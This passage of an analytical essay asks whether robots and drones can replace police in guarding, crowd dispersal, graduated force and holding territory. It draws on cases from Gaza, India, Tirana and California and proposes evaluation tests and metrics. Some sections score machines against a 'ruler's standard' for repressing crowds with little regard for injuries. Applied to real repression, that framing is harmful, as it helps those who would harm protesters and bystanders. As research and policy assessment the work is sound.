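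Machines that only watch can still replace many guards, because one response team can serve many sites. Suppose 20 depots each have one guard at all hours, which takes 96 officers at 4.8 per post. If robots do the watching and one pair of officers drives to every alarm, the same depots need about 10 officers, plus operators and repair staff. With three alarms a day across the city, this arrangement may work well for years.

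This arrangement fails when many alarms come at once. In an uprising, people might enter a dozen depots in the same hour, and the pair could reach only one or two of them. A ruler who has dismissed the other 86 officers saves money in quiet times but needs them back during an uprising, when they are most likely to refuse. The time to a physical response should therefore be measured in a drill with many simultaneous alarms, because an average over an ordinary year would hide the problem.

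### A test for a replaced post

A force could test whether a machine has taken over a post by removing the officer and observing the results. It would first record what officers do at its posts over several months, including rare events such as stops and arrests. It would then withdraw the officers from randomly chosen posts for at least 90 days, including nights and bad weather, and keep officers at the other posts for comparison. The force would count standby teams that exist only to rescue the robots as officers still in place.

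Testers would then pose as uncooperative people. Some would present someone else's pass, ignore the warning and keep walking, or climb the fence at four in the morning. Observers who work for neither the police nor the machine's maker would record how each attempt ended. The machine would have to keep the person out or hold them safely, in about the time the officer used to take. Everyone who helped the machine would be counted, including the maker's engineers.

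A standard rule of thumb is that if a machine detects all of n intrusion attempts, its true miss rate is below 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a robot misses fewer than 2 per cent of intruders therefore takes about 150 attempts without a miss, or ten at each of 15 posts. A machine that misses nearly half of intruders could still detect all five intruders in a demonstration.

Hangzhou's robots could not currently pass a test of guarding, because they cannot stop a rider who refuses to comply. They might pass a narrower test of watching and warning, and it would be fair to record that result as long as nobody reports it as a pass for guarding.

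No responsible police chief would leave a busy station without officers for a test, so closed sites such as depots are a safer place to begin. In public places, officers could wait out of sight with orders to step in if someone might get hurt, and each intervention would count as a failed attempt by the machine.

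## Measuring crowd control

A guard mostly deals with one intruder at a time. A crowd is harder to handle because thousands of people can see how police treat the others and decide together whether to leave. Policing a crowd involves five tasks, and machines have done only parts of them.

| What police do | What machines have done |
|---|---|
| Negotiate with the organisers | Broadcast messages |
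| Channel a march along a route | Watch the route from the air |
| Block a road or building | Drop tear gas on people who approach |
| Disperse a crowd | Drop or fire tear gas, and fire sponge-tipped bullets |
| Remove individuals | Help officers find them |

There appears to be no case of a machine taking hold of a protester.

### Tear gas from drones

Israel was the first country to drop tear gas from drones on a large scale, during the 2018 protests along the Gaza fence. The army said the Border Police operated the drone, according to DroneDJ's *Israel is using drones to drop tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018). About 30,000 Palestinians demonstrated near the border on 30 March, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). A police spokesman quoted by Channels TV said the aim was to keep people out of certain areas.

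The drones did not replace soldiers that day. The army's chief of staff had announced that more than 100 snipers would be in place. Israeli forces killed 16 people and live fire injured 758, according to the Gaza health ministry's figures in Firstpost's *16 dead as clashes erupt near Gaza-Israel border*.

The gas also reached people who were not protesting. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, describes a drone gassing a tent of women and children about 500 metres from the border. The two groups campaign on such weapons, but they also cite a UN inquiry that found a drone had gassed a clearly marked field hospital.

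Police in India used drones to fire tear gas at farmers who set out for Delhi in February 2024 to demand guaranteed crop prices. Tech Policy Press' *India clamps down on dissent with drones* reports that civil rights groups called this the first such use against civilians in India. In SabrangIndia's *Farmers protest braving tear gas blockades state obstructions farmers journey towards Delhi* (2024), a farmers' leader put the crowd at Shambhu, on the border between Punjab and Haryana, at about 10,000. Editorji's *Haryana police use drone to drop tear gas shells on protesting farmers* reports that Haryana had 114 companies of police and paramilitaries on duty. If a company has about 100 people, that is perhaps 11,000, but they were spread across the state, so comparing this total with the crowd at Shambhu would be misleading.

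Nagpal and Rahar (2024) report in *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border* that at least 110 farmers were injured on the first day at Shambhu and a second crossing, Khanauri. Sharma reports in *Battleground Shambhu* that officers were still pushing the crowd back with tear gas and rubber bullets on the second day.

Haryana stopped the march with the help of concrete walls, barbed wire and pits. But the farmers camped at the border, and the highway stayed blocked for 400 days. In March 2025 Punjab stationed more than 5,000 police at the two sites. At Khanauri they went from tent to tent and detained over 200 people, according to The Tribune's *Over 5,000 police personnel have been stationed at the Shambhu and Khanauri* (2025).

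Haryana's police chief, Shatrujeet Kapur, credits drones with managing the 2024 protests. In August 2025 he presented a plan in which drones would first broadcast a warning, then spray protesters with ink so that police could identify them later, and finally drop tear gas. The Tribune's *Police to deploy drones to manage large-scale protests* reports his claim that this takes "minimal manpower", and that 23 officers had completed the training. The live demo involved two companies and three riot vehicles, according to The Week's *Haryana Police presents live demo of 'drone-based contactless' law and order management* (2025). It was held on a police parade ground, where nobody had a reason to stay and resist.

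The most recent case is from Tirana, Albania, on 28 November 2026. Protesters calling for the prime minister's resignation threw stones and petrol bombs at police, according to Anadolu's *8 injured, 3 arrested as protesters clash with police in Albanian capital*. Telegraf's *Pogledajte kako je policija u Tirani na demonstrante bacala suzavac IZ DRONOVA!* (2026) shows drones dropping tear gas. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?*, police used the drones alongside water cannon and reportedly gave no warning. The government had not confirmed the drones' role by the following day, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. 24 Orë, an outlet critical of the government, reported in *Shikoni pamjet* (2026) that nearly 2,000 police were on duty.

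### Remotely operated turrets

In 2022 Israel's army installed remotely operated guns in the occupied West Bank, two on a guard tower above the Al Arub refugee camp and one at a checkpoint in Hebron (The New Arab, 2022). The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) cites the manufacturer's chief executive as saying that a person always chooses the target and the ammunition. Software then tracks the target and times the shot.

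The operators sit inside the tower, out of reach of stones. The army says this protects soldiers and makes stray shots less likely, which is plausible. Residents say the guns fire without warning and have repeatedly filled the camp with gas. One resident described soldiers storming the camp almost every night while the gun fired. So the turret took over some of the shooting, but soldiers still had to enter the camp on foot.

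### Cameras, loudspeakers and ground robots

Police use most drones at protests only to watch the crowd. Los Angeles police flew drones 31 times over a protest in January 2026 and 32 times over another in March, according to The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026). Pilots and officers on the ground can watch the video. Tens of thousands of people came to the March protest, and police later arrested 75 of them. The drones' manufacturer has shown two officers operating eight drones at once, a fan-out of four. But the drones in that demonstration followed and identified people, which is a very different task from dispersing them.

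Police can use drones with loudspeakers to give orders from the air. Israel set up seven units of these drones, one for each police district, and uses them partly to monitor demonstrations, according to Ynet's *Drones, data and detectives*. Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026) reports that Turkish police have used similar drones to disperse people drinking in public. A few drinkers have much less reason to stay than a crowd that wants to bring down a government, so drones that can disperse the drinkers may not be able to disperse the crowd.

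No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a ground robot dispersing a protest, although Isaacs and colleagues mention that police outside the United States have used robots armed with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (armed police units for dangerous incidents) in the United States and Canada use the robot dog Spot, according to its manufacturer, cited in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). The Portland Police Bureau says its Spot is unarmed and not for patrol. New York's rules require an operator at the scene to control tactical robots continuously, according to the NYPD (2026).

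ABC7 San Francisco's *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to spend up to $2 million on Spot robots. At the roughly $150,000 per robot that Portland paid, $2 million would buy about 13. Their stated purpose is inspection and hazard assessment, and 13 remotely driven robots could not do much to a large crowd.

### Fear, scattering and physical control

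A street can be empty because people were too frightened to come, because they came and then scattered, or because police physically removed or blocked them. An assessor who sees only the empty street may credit robots and drones with the ability to deter, disperse and physically remove or block a crowd.

Fear is the hardest to measure, because nobody counts the people who stayed at home. Turnout at similar earlier protests gives a rough comparison, and researchers can survey people about whether they had meant to go. The Los Angeles drones began circling at 2 p.m., three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to leave. The drones may have discouraged some people from joining, but the size of the crowd alone cannot show how many.

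Scattering a crowd is easier to see but easy to overrate. In Tirana, water cannon drove protesters from the main square into side streets, 24 Orë reports. Someone watching only camera footage of the square would have counted this as a success, even though officers still had a crowd to deal with in the side streets.

Physical control matters most for people who will not leave. Of the 75 people arrested in Los Angeles, 74 had simply failed to disperse when ordered. Drones could film them, but officers had to take them away. Physical control also lasts longer. Arora (2025) reports that demonstrations against the clearance of the Indian camps led to more detentions the next day. But the camps did not return, and nine days after the clearance Punjab told the Supreme Court that both sites were clear, according to News On AIR (2025).

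People who run from a drone may also be running from the police they expect to follow it. In Gaza, people had good reason to run, since soldiers were firing live rounds. If a ruler's officers had refused to act and the crowd knew it, people might walk out of the gas and come back once it cleared. No government seems to have tried to disperse a large, determined crowd with machines alone, so nobody knows whether people would return.

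### Six measures of a crowd operation

The reports from Tirana are detailed enough to show how six measures would work, and what is still missing.

| Measure | How to count it | Tirana, 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| People managed per human present | Crowd size ÷ everyone on the police side, including operators and nearby reserves | Thousands ÷ nearly 2,000 |
| Time to disperse | Minutes from the order to leave until nine-tenths of the crowd has gone | Unknown; 24 Orë reported tension still rising about four hours after the start |
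| Return | Share of the crowd that gathers again within two days, there or nearby | Share unknown, but protests followed on each of the next two days |
| Injuries | Number per 1,000 people, separately for protesters, bystanders and officers | 61 people in UNN's report; 17 officers in 24 Orë |
| Arrests completed | People in custody ÷ people police tried to arrest | 12 arrests; attempts unknown |
| Machines lost | Machines destroyed, captured or grounded per 100 hours of use | At least one drone; hours unknown |

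The first measure, the number of people in the crowd per officer, is easy to inflate by counting only the officers on the street. Suppose 1,000 officers manage a crowd of 10,000, or 10 people per officer. Police then bring in drones, leave 500 officers on the street, keep 380 in buses nearby and assign 20 to operate the drones. The ratio is 20 people per officer if only those on the street are counted, but about 11 if all 900 are. The drones have halved the number of officers visible to the crowd but reduced the total by only a tenth.

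Injury counts should include the time they were taken. Anadolu's early report from Tirana counted eight people injured, based on hospital admissions up to 2 p.m., while UNN's figure the next day was 61. Neither count separates injuries caused by gas from the air, gas from the ground, water cannon and stones, so they cannot show whether drones made the operation safer or more dangerous. To find out, an assessor would need to compare several protests by the same movement in the same city, some policed with drones and some without.

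### Why tear gas can unite a crowd

The psychologist Stephen Reicher studied the 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol and found that the crowd chose its targets. People attacked the police and left most homes and local shops alone, which is hard to reconcile with the old idea that people in a crowd stop thinking rationally. Reicher and Clifford Stott later developed the elaborated social identity model, an account of how peaceful crowds turn violent.

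The escalation begins with a crowd of separate groups, most of whom do not want a fight. Police see one dangerous mass and use force against all of it. Because police have treated everyone alike, people who thought of themselves as law-abiding now have something in common with the few who came to fight. They come to see the police as the ones breaking the rules, so they stop restraining the violent minority and may join it. This seems to confirm to the police that the whole crowd is dangerous, and they use more force.

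Stott and colleagues compared two kinds of policing during the 2004 European football championship in Portugal. In the host cities, officers in ordinary uniform mixed with England fans and kept riot units out of sight, and there was very little disorder. In the resort of Albufeira, where a different force used more traditional riot tactics, there were two nights of rioting. These results fit the model but don't prove it, because the places and the fans also differed.

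Tear gas affects everyone who breathes it, so by this account dropping it from a drone risks uniting the crowd. A machine that acted only against the person throwing stones might avoid that. The turrets' manufacturer says they can lock onto one individual, but that doesn't help when they fill a whole camp with gas. Loudspeaker drones could help police tell people at the back which way is open. Negotiation is harder to automate. Software can hold a conversation, but an organiser who wants another half-hour in the square needs someone with the authority to grant it.

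Force can also bring more people onto the streets later. In Kyiv, riot police beat a few hundred mostly young protesters off the main square on 30 November 2013, and hundreds of thousands of people came out the next day. David Hess and Brian Martin argue that repression backfires when people see it as unjust and news of it reaches a large audience. But the killings in Beijing in 1989 ended the protests there, and in a 2007 review of the research, Christian Davenport found that repression sometimes reduced later protest, sometimes increased it and sometimes made no difference.

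The crowd in Tirana returned the next day, when another 12 people were hurt (Politika, 2026). Police made ten arrests after a protest on 30 November (24 Orë). But the protests had already lasted about 170 days, so people might well have returned even if no drones had been used. Backfire matters to a ruler even if machines never refuse an order, because it increases the number of people the machines have to control.

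### What crowds do to machines

Counts of lost machines are often disputed. At Shambhu, The Irish Times (2024) reported that farmers had brought down many police drones, while an official told Sharma that the Ambala police had not lost any that way. Both could be right, because a paramilitary unit released the gas, according to Deccan Herald's *What are drone tear smoke launchers used by Haryana*, and the official's statement would not cover any drones that unit lost. An assessor should ask each operator for flight logs and repair records.

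Crowds can reach machines on the ground. During the protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned at least five driverless Waymo taxis, and the company suspended its service downtown. A crowd in San Francisco had burned another in February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations. These attacks show that some people will readily destroy a machine with nobody inside, perhaps more readily than they would attack an officer. They are weak evidence about police robots, though, because the taxis' designers did not expect riots and no officers were protecting the taxis.

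Even one person can damage the machines police use. Police1's *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a man in Oregon damaged both a drone and a robot that police had sent into a house to find him. Officers then sent in a dog, which subdued him even though he hit it with a pipe.

Machines can also give officers extra work. In October 2026 a police observation drone fell onto a boulevard in Tirana during a protest. *Rrëzohet droni i policisë, efektivët ndërhyjnë me “mish e shpirt”* (Gashi, 2026) reports that protesters approached the drone and officers stepped in to protect it.

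## Measuring whether robots can tell compliance from resistance and use graduated force

After police order a crowd to leave, some people usually remain. A few are defying the order, but others did not hear it, cannot walk fast or are looking for a child. An officer has to tell them apart and use no more force than each person's conduct calls for. Graduated force rises and falls with that conduct, ranging from standing in view to firing a gun.

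### The steps of an encounter

Two United Nations documents set the usual standard for police use of force. Under the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), police should try non-violent means first and may shoot only to counter a grave threat to life or safety. The *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) covers batons, tear gas, Tasers and similar weapons. Its advance text, United Nations (2019), adds detail on delay, vulnerable people and remote force.

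| Step | What police should do | What a machine would have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Identify themselves, and keep back if that makes force less likely | Whether waiting endangers anyone |
| Order | Give a clear warning before shooting | Whether the person can hear and understand it |
| Waiting | Leave enough time to obey | How long this person needs |
| Reading the response | Take special care with children, disabled people and others at higher risk | Whether the person is refusing, confused or unable |
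| Choosing force | Use the minimum, in proportion to the threat | How dangerous the person is at this moment |
| Stopping | Use force only as far as the task requires, never as punishment | Whether a movement is resistance or pain |
| Restraint | Use force on prisoners only when strictly necessary | How hard it is pressing, and whether the person can breathe |
| Care | Get medical help as early as possible | Whether someone who has gone quiet is hurt |

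Passive resistance is a particular problem for machines. Under the guidance, police may not use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey. If someone sits down in a gateway and refuses to move, officers can lift them instead. A machine that can only broadcast orders, spray gas or shoot may have no lawful option except to wait.

Robots have some advantages under these rules. Police should delay contact if doing so makes force less likely and endangers nobody, and a robot can often wait where an officer would be at risk. Self-defence, one of the main grounds on which an officer may lawfully shoot, hardly applies to a robot. But the United Nations guidance puts special limits on remote force, because distance makes it harder to assess a situation and resolve it peacefully. It calls for an appropriate measure of human control over any force.

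Both documents also protect officers who refuse an unlawful order to use force. Under the United Nations principles, obedience is no defense for officers who knew an order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. The legal limits on force therefore depend partly on officers being able to refuse orders, and replacing them with machines might remove that check.

### Whether software can read the scene

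No published benchmark seems to test whether an AI model can watch an encounter as it happens and choose a lawful level of force. The closest tests use recordings from police body cameras. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested AI systems on 27 British recordings totalling 118 minutes, including footage of Taser use, handcuffing and roadside searches. The systems had to list what happened and when, and transcribe who said what.

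The best system had an F1 score of 63.1 out of 100 for detecting events. F1 combines the share of reported events that were right with the share of real events that the system found. The recordings did not support 13.6 per cent of the events it reported. It also attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, so it could record an officer's threat as a suspect's. On recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, its F1 score fell to 49.7.

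Mustafa and Husain call this a pilot study. Most of the recordings came from news outlets, which favour severe incidents. Newer models may do better than the ones they tested. The systems also had an easier task than a robot would in one respect, because they processed the footage after the event, in stretches of up to two minutes. Other tools for this footage are also meant for later use. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a system that answers officers' questions about recordings for training and review.

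Camera footage also tends to be least clear when it matters most, such as during a struggle. Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, labelled 428 ten-second clips from Rochester, New York. In 19 per cent of them, darkness, blur or an obstruction hid so much that people could not tell where the officer was. The same was true of 27 of the 53 clips with intense, irregular movement, such as might occur in a struggle. A camera on a robot might shake less than one on an officer's chest, but a person grappling with the robot could still cover it.

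Their best model for judging movement was right 88 per cent of the time. But 81 per cent of the labelled clips showed routine movement, so a program that classified every clip as routine would have scored about 81 per cent on the full set. SUPCON's accuracy figure for its Hangzhou robots has the same weakness.

Wording can cause errors too. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), a model was told to leave out weapons, fire, vehicles and injuries unless it saw them, but 91 per cent of its descriptions ended by saying that none were visible, sometimes right after describing a gun. A neutral instruction mostly fixed this. In the same study, software marked 715 lines of speech as threatening when the definition of a threat included giving orders, but only 129 when it required a threat of violence. Most of the clips came from films, web videos and news, so these rates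 may not carry over to policing, where people give orders constantly.

Recognising an object is easier than recognising intent. British police already use KnifeHunter, which Mustafa and Husain describe in the same paper, to match photographs of seized knives to a catalogue. When about 125,000 other images were mixed in, its average precision was 85.7 per cent on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 per cent on hard ones, many of which came from investigations. Even a perfect match would not show a robot whether the person holding the knife was about to drop it.

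There seem to be no published error rates for recognising surrender on a street. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists basic signs of surrender among recognition problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its example of an easy problem is software that finds red crosses on hospital tents and trucks, symbols that are meant to be recognised. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most people whom the law protects in war wear no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to recognise for itself that someone was wounded, unarmed or giving up. A police robot would have the same problem, because nearly everyone it met would wear no emblem.

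### What 95 per cent accuracy means at a gate

Suppose 10,000 people pass a gate each day and 1 in 1,000 resists. A machine correctly classifies 95 per cent of the people who resist and 95 per cent of those who comply.

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5

About 2 per cent of the machine's alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,000 complying people.

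The harm from a false alarm depends on what the machine does next. Repeating the order would delay 500 harmless people a day by a few seconds, while firing a Taser would injure them. Graduated force is therefore partly a protection against error, because each step gives the machine another chance to detect a mistake. If the mistakes in the two checks were independent, a second check with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms from 500 to 25 and still identify nine of the ten people resisting.

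The two checks would often not be independent. If 1 in 100 people cannot hear or follow a spoken order, that is 100 people a day, ten times as many as are resisting. Most of them will fail the second check for the same reason they failed the first. Repeating the order in another form, such as a light, a sign or a second language, would help more than a more accurate camera.

A person could check every alarm instead, though that person could also refuse to. At two minutes each, 509 alarms would take about 17 hours a day, or 119 hours a week, which would need three to five staff. Keeping one officer at the gate around the clock takes five or six, so the machine saves many staff only if the gate used to need several officers at once.

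### Whether people obey robots

Most people obey police before anyone touches them, and graduated force depends on this. If fewer people obeyed robots, robots would have to use force more often than officers do.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of whether people obey robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes one in which a small, harmless-looking robot or a person in a lab coat told people to keep working at a dull task. In 2025 Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland had people change computer file extensions under the supervision of a humanoid robot or a person. Maj and two of those colleagues had earlier repeated Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which people believe they are giving another person electric shocks. Science in Poland reports that 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor.

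| Task | Obeyed the robot | Obeyed the person | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull task | 46% | 86% | IEEE Spectrum |
| Changing file extensions | 63% | 75% | SWPS University |
| Apparent electric shocks | 90% | 90% | Science in Poland |

Even the 12-point gap in the second row would matter to police. Out of 100 people, 37 would disobey the robot and 25 would disobey the person, so the robot would have to deal with almost 50% more disobedient people. People also worked more slowly for the robot, taking 82 seconds per file compared with 23 for the person. The equal rates in the third row are weaker evidence than they look, because a study with 20 people in each group could easily miss a fairly large difference.

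These experiments resemble policing only loosely. The participants had volunteered, risked nothing real by disobeying, and presumably trusted the institution behind the robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, some people in such studies thought the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual, or saw a human as the real authority. Someone ordered to the ground by a police robot might react the same way. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* found that about half of participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop, and detected no effect from the robot's type of body. A more imposing robot may therefore not increase compliance much, although none of these robots could hurt anyone.

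*Comply or resist?* points out that there is little research on robots whose main job is to make people comply. It cites a Norwegian study in which fishers were less willing to accept monitoring by drone than inspections by the coastguard. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites one experiment in which people were more likely to obey a robot with greater authority and another in which they were less likely to. People were also less willing to accept punishment from a robot.

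McClurg's own experiment is unusual because the participants played determined opponents. In a virtual copy of a school, 150 men played a gunman trying to shoot as many people as possible in five minutes. The most effective robots moved into the gunman's path and used sirens, lights and smoke, reducing the number of victims by 46.6 per cent compared with no robot. Lights and sirens without smoke made no significant difference. The robots delayed the gunmen but did not make them obey.

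An assessor should therefore look for the share of people who disobey police robots on real streets. For traffic offences, this would be the share of Hangzhou riders who ignored all three warnings, but that figure is missing. It would still be hard to apply to an uprising, because riders know that officers will follow up.

### Taking hold of someone

In the best-known recent case of a machine disarming a person, the man did not resist. On 18 June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where a wanted man was hiding. He did not answer negotiators. A drone found him in a corner of the garage holding a knife, and deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. They taped a strong magnet to a drone, and a pilot flew it close enough to pull the knife away.

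California officers used a magnet attached to a drone to disarm a man inside a home during a standoff. He turned out to have an altered level of consciousness, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026), and Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* describes him as apparently unconscious. Schneier's *Robot Police Officers* (2026) called the flight a small step towards robot police. Several readers replied that the man had not even tightened his grip, and that the magnet would have failed if he had.

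The drone helped by letting deputies wait and removing the knife without a shot, which is close to the standard in the UN guidance. But a person flew it, and the deputies could not tell from the video whether the man was unconscious or waiting to ambush them, so software would probably have had difficulty too. A robot dog then cleared debris, and a police dog seized and bit the man. In the Oregon case two months later, where the suspect did fight back, it again took a police dog to subdue him.

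These cases suggest that machines are weakest in the middle of the range of force, where an officer would take someone by the arm. They can stand in view and give orders, as in Hangzhou, and they can kill, as in Dallas in 2016. They can also deliver tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets from a distance, and the company Axon announced a drone with a Taser before pausing its development, according to Isaacs and colleagues. A robot that cannot take hold of someone has to give up, call a person or use a weapon.

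Physically restraining someone is difficult even for humans. Someone lying face down under an officer's weight may struggle because they cannot breathe, and the officer may mistake this for resistance and press harder. A robot would need to measure how hard it is pressing, notice signs of distress and let go quickly. The ability to fold laundry or assemble parts is weak evidence that a robot could do this, because those tasks do not involve responding to a person who may panic.

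### A test with people who only seem to resist

A useful test would include both people who resist and people whose behaviour only looks like resistance. Testers would disable the robot's weapons and have its software record what the robot would have done.

| Person | What the tester does | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf | Walks on with their back turned | Move into view and signal visibly |
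| Confused | Comes closer and repeats a question | Back away, speak simply and call a person |
| Injured | Stays on the ground when told to get up | Call for medical help |
| Frightened | Freezes or runs | Allow more time, and follow without force |
| Passively resisting | Sits down and refuses to move | Wait, or lift them without injury |
| Attacking, then giving up | Lunges, then drops the weapon | Stop using force at once |

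Deaf people should play the deaf pedestrians, because a hearing actor may flinch at a shout. A deaf person and a defiant one may look the same from behind. The right next step with either is to try another way of communicating, so the machine does not have to tell them apart.

Some encounters should come in matched pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the tester's skin colour, age or clothing. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used this method on 11 language models, with pairs of emergency calls in English and Chinese. Describing the suspect as a Black man had no overall effect in three of the five scenarios. In the most racially loaded scenario, it most often made the models treat the call as less urgent. A tester who looked only for harsher treatment would have missed this effect, even though a delayed response can also hurt people.

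De-escalation needs its own score, because a record of force used does not show how many confrontations the machine calmed. *DeEscalWild* (2026), a benchmark for police training, scores how far an officer's words move a whole conversation towards a peaceful end. One AI model plays the officer and another the civilian. With human testers, the score could be

de-escalation rate = refusals that ended in compliance without force ÷ refusals that could have ended that way

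Evaluators could fix the lower number in advance by secretly telling some testers to give in if they get a clear explanation and a minute to think, and others never to give in.

Evaluators would also record how often the machine chose more force than an independent panel thought justified, how long it kept using force after a person gave up, and how many attackers it failed to stop. They need all three measures because a machine that never used force would score perfectly on the first two but could not stop an attacker. Experienced officers should face the same testers so that the machine's results can be compared with theirs.

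Showing that a machine uses wrongful force on fewer than 1 in 1,000 people would take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, by the same rule of thumb as for missed intruders. Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the machine would use wrongful force about ten times a day at the gate with 10,000 daily visitors.

### Whether a machine should decide

In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro grants that engineers might build a system that lets police robots recognise raised hands. Asaro argues that applying the legal rules on force would be much harder, because they depend on whether a threat is real and imminent and whether anything milder would work. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2014 report to the General Assembly that remote and autonomous force raises special problems in policing, where officers are supposed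 to protect the person in front of them if they can. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applies similar objections to autonomous weapons in war and policing, and adds that victims might find nobody to hold responsible.

Asaro's argument about judgement is partly empirical, so a machine that did well on a good test would weaken it. Heyns and Human Rights Watch also make an argument based on dignity, which even an error rate of zero would not answer. They say a machine should not decide to end a human life because it cannot understand what that life is worth.

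The usual reply is that officers also make mistakes and abuse their power. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) argue that robots could reduce misconduct through fewer face-to-face encounters and more objective policing, though they warn that robots could also allow new kinds of abuse. Their argument is strongest for tasks such as recording a traffic offence, and weaker when someone refuses to comply and a person or machine still has to confront them.

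Officers make mistakes. In two of the 27 recordings that Mustafa and Husain collected, officers were restraining a person who turned out to be the victim. The recordings over-represent serious and disputed cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often officers make this mistake. The Washington Post has counted about 1,000 fatal police shootings a year in the United States, and roughly 6 per cent of the people killed were unarmed. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 61.5 million people had contact with the police in 2018 and that about 2 per cent of them experienced force or the threat of it.

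These figures imply that police fatally shoot about one unarmed person for every million people they deal with. This is a crude measure of error, since some unarmed people are dangerous and some armed people are not. Showing that a robot does no worse would take about three million encounters without such a death. Officers make lesser mistakes far more often, and a robot might outperform them on those much sooner.

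Body cameras are another possible remedy for misconduct. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial by Barak Ariel and colleagues in which officers were roughly half as likely to use force on shifts when they wore cameras, although a later review found inconsistent effects. Software errors could also spread further than one officer's misconduct on a single beat, because a bad update could affect every robot in the country on the same morning. The manufacturer could then correct all of them at once if it chose to.

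### A lawful standard and a ruler's standard

A police force that respects the law needs a machine that rarely hurts harmless people, stops when resistance stops and looks after anyone it injures. On current evidence, no machine comes close to meeting this standard, except in tasks that involve no force. A ruler who does not care about errors could use a much less capable machine. If the machine at the gate fired at everyone it flagged, it would hit nearly all of the people who resisted. It would also hit 500 others, but this would be a problem for the ruler only if their injuries led to more resistance.

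In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which targets people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets them for where they live or who they are. Selective violence gives people a reason to obey. Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence often fails because obeying no longer keeps anyone safe, and people may then turn to a rival who can protect them.

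At the imaginary gate, someone who always complies has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each pass. If they pass through on 20 working days a month and the errors are independent, their chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the errors are not independent, a smaller group gets flagged repeatedly. Either way, many people would learn that complying does not protect them.

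Studies of actual wars have produced conflicting findings. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas found that bombing hamlets in South Vietnam tended to shift control towards the communist insurgents. Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell more in Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled than in similar villages it had not shelled. Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence to work better when the government is far stronger than its rivals, because people then have nobody else to turn to. A ruler facing unarmed protesters may be in that position, so it is uncertain how much a high error rate would hurt the ruler.

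Machines could also make repression more selective. Kalyvas emphasises that governments usually depend on local people to tell them whom to punish, and cameras and databases could supply some of that information. A ruler might then accept a robot that recognises faces on a list well but judges conduct poorly. Such a robot would fail most of the tests in the table because it would pursue a listed person even if they were surrendering.

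An assessor should therefore report two results for each task, one against the lawful standard and one against the ruler's. For a checkpoint, the result by the ruler's standard might be the share of people who turn back when a robot orders them to, however many it injures. Arrest is a harder task by either standard. A ruler who wants to question suspects, try them or exchange them needs them alive, and capturing them alive still takes people, sometimes with dogs.

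## Measuring the holding of territory

Arrests and searches take minutes, but holding an area means that its residents keep obeying for weeks. Soldiers often use "holding" more narrowly, to mean denying ground to an enemy. A minefield can do this for years by stopping anyone from crossing, but it does not govern anyone. Governing succeeds when residents cross with permission, stay indoors during a curfew and let officers search their cars.

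Most evidence of machines holding territory comes from the front in Ukraine and concerns denial, or keeping the enemy out. In NV's *Azov commander says drones and artillery hold front without infantry* (2026), a battalion commander describes sections of the front that surveillance and firepower defend with no Ukrainian infantry present. But in Zakharchenko's *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* (2026), a ground-robot operator says, "Where there is no infantry, it is not yet our territory." Both can be true because an army can deny a place to the enemy without controlling it.

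### The robot that covered a position for 45 days

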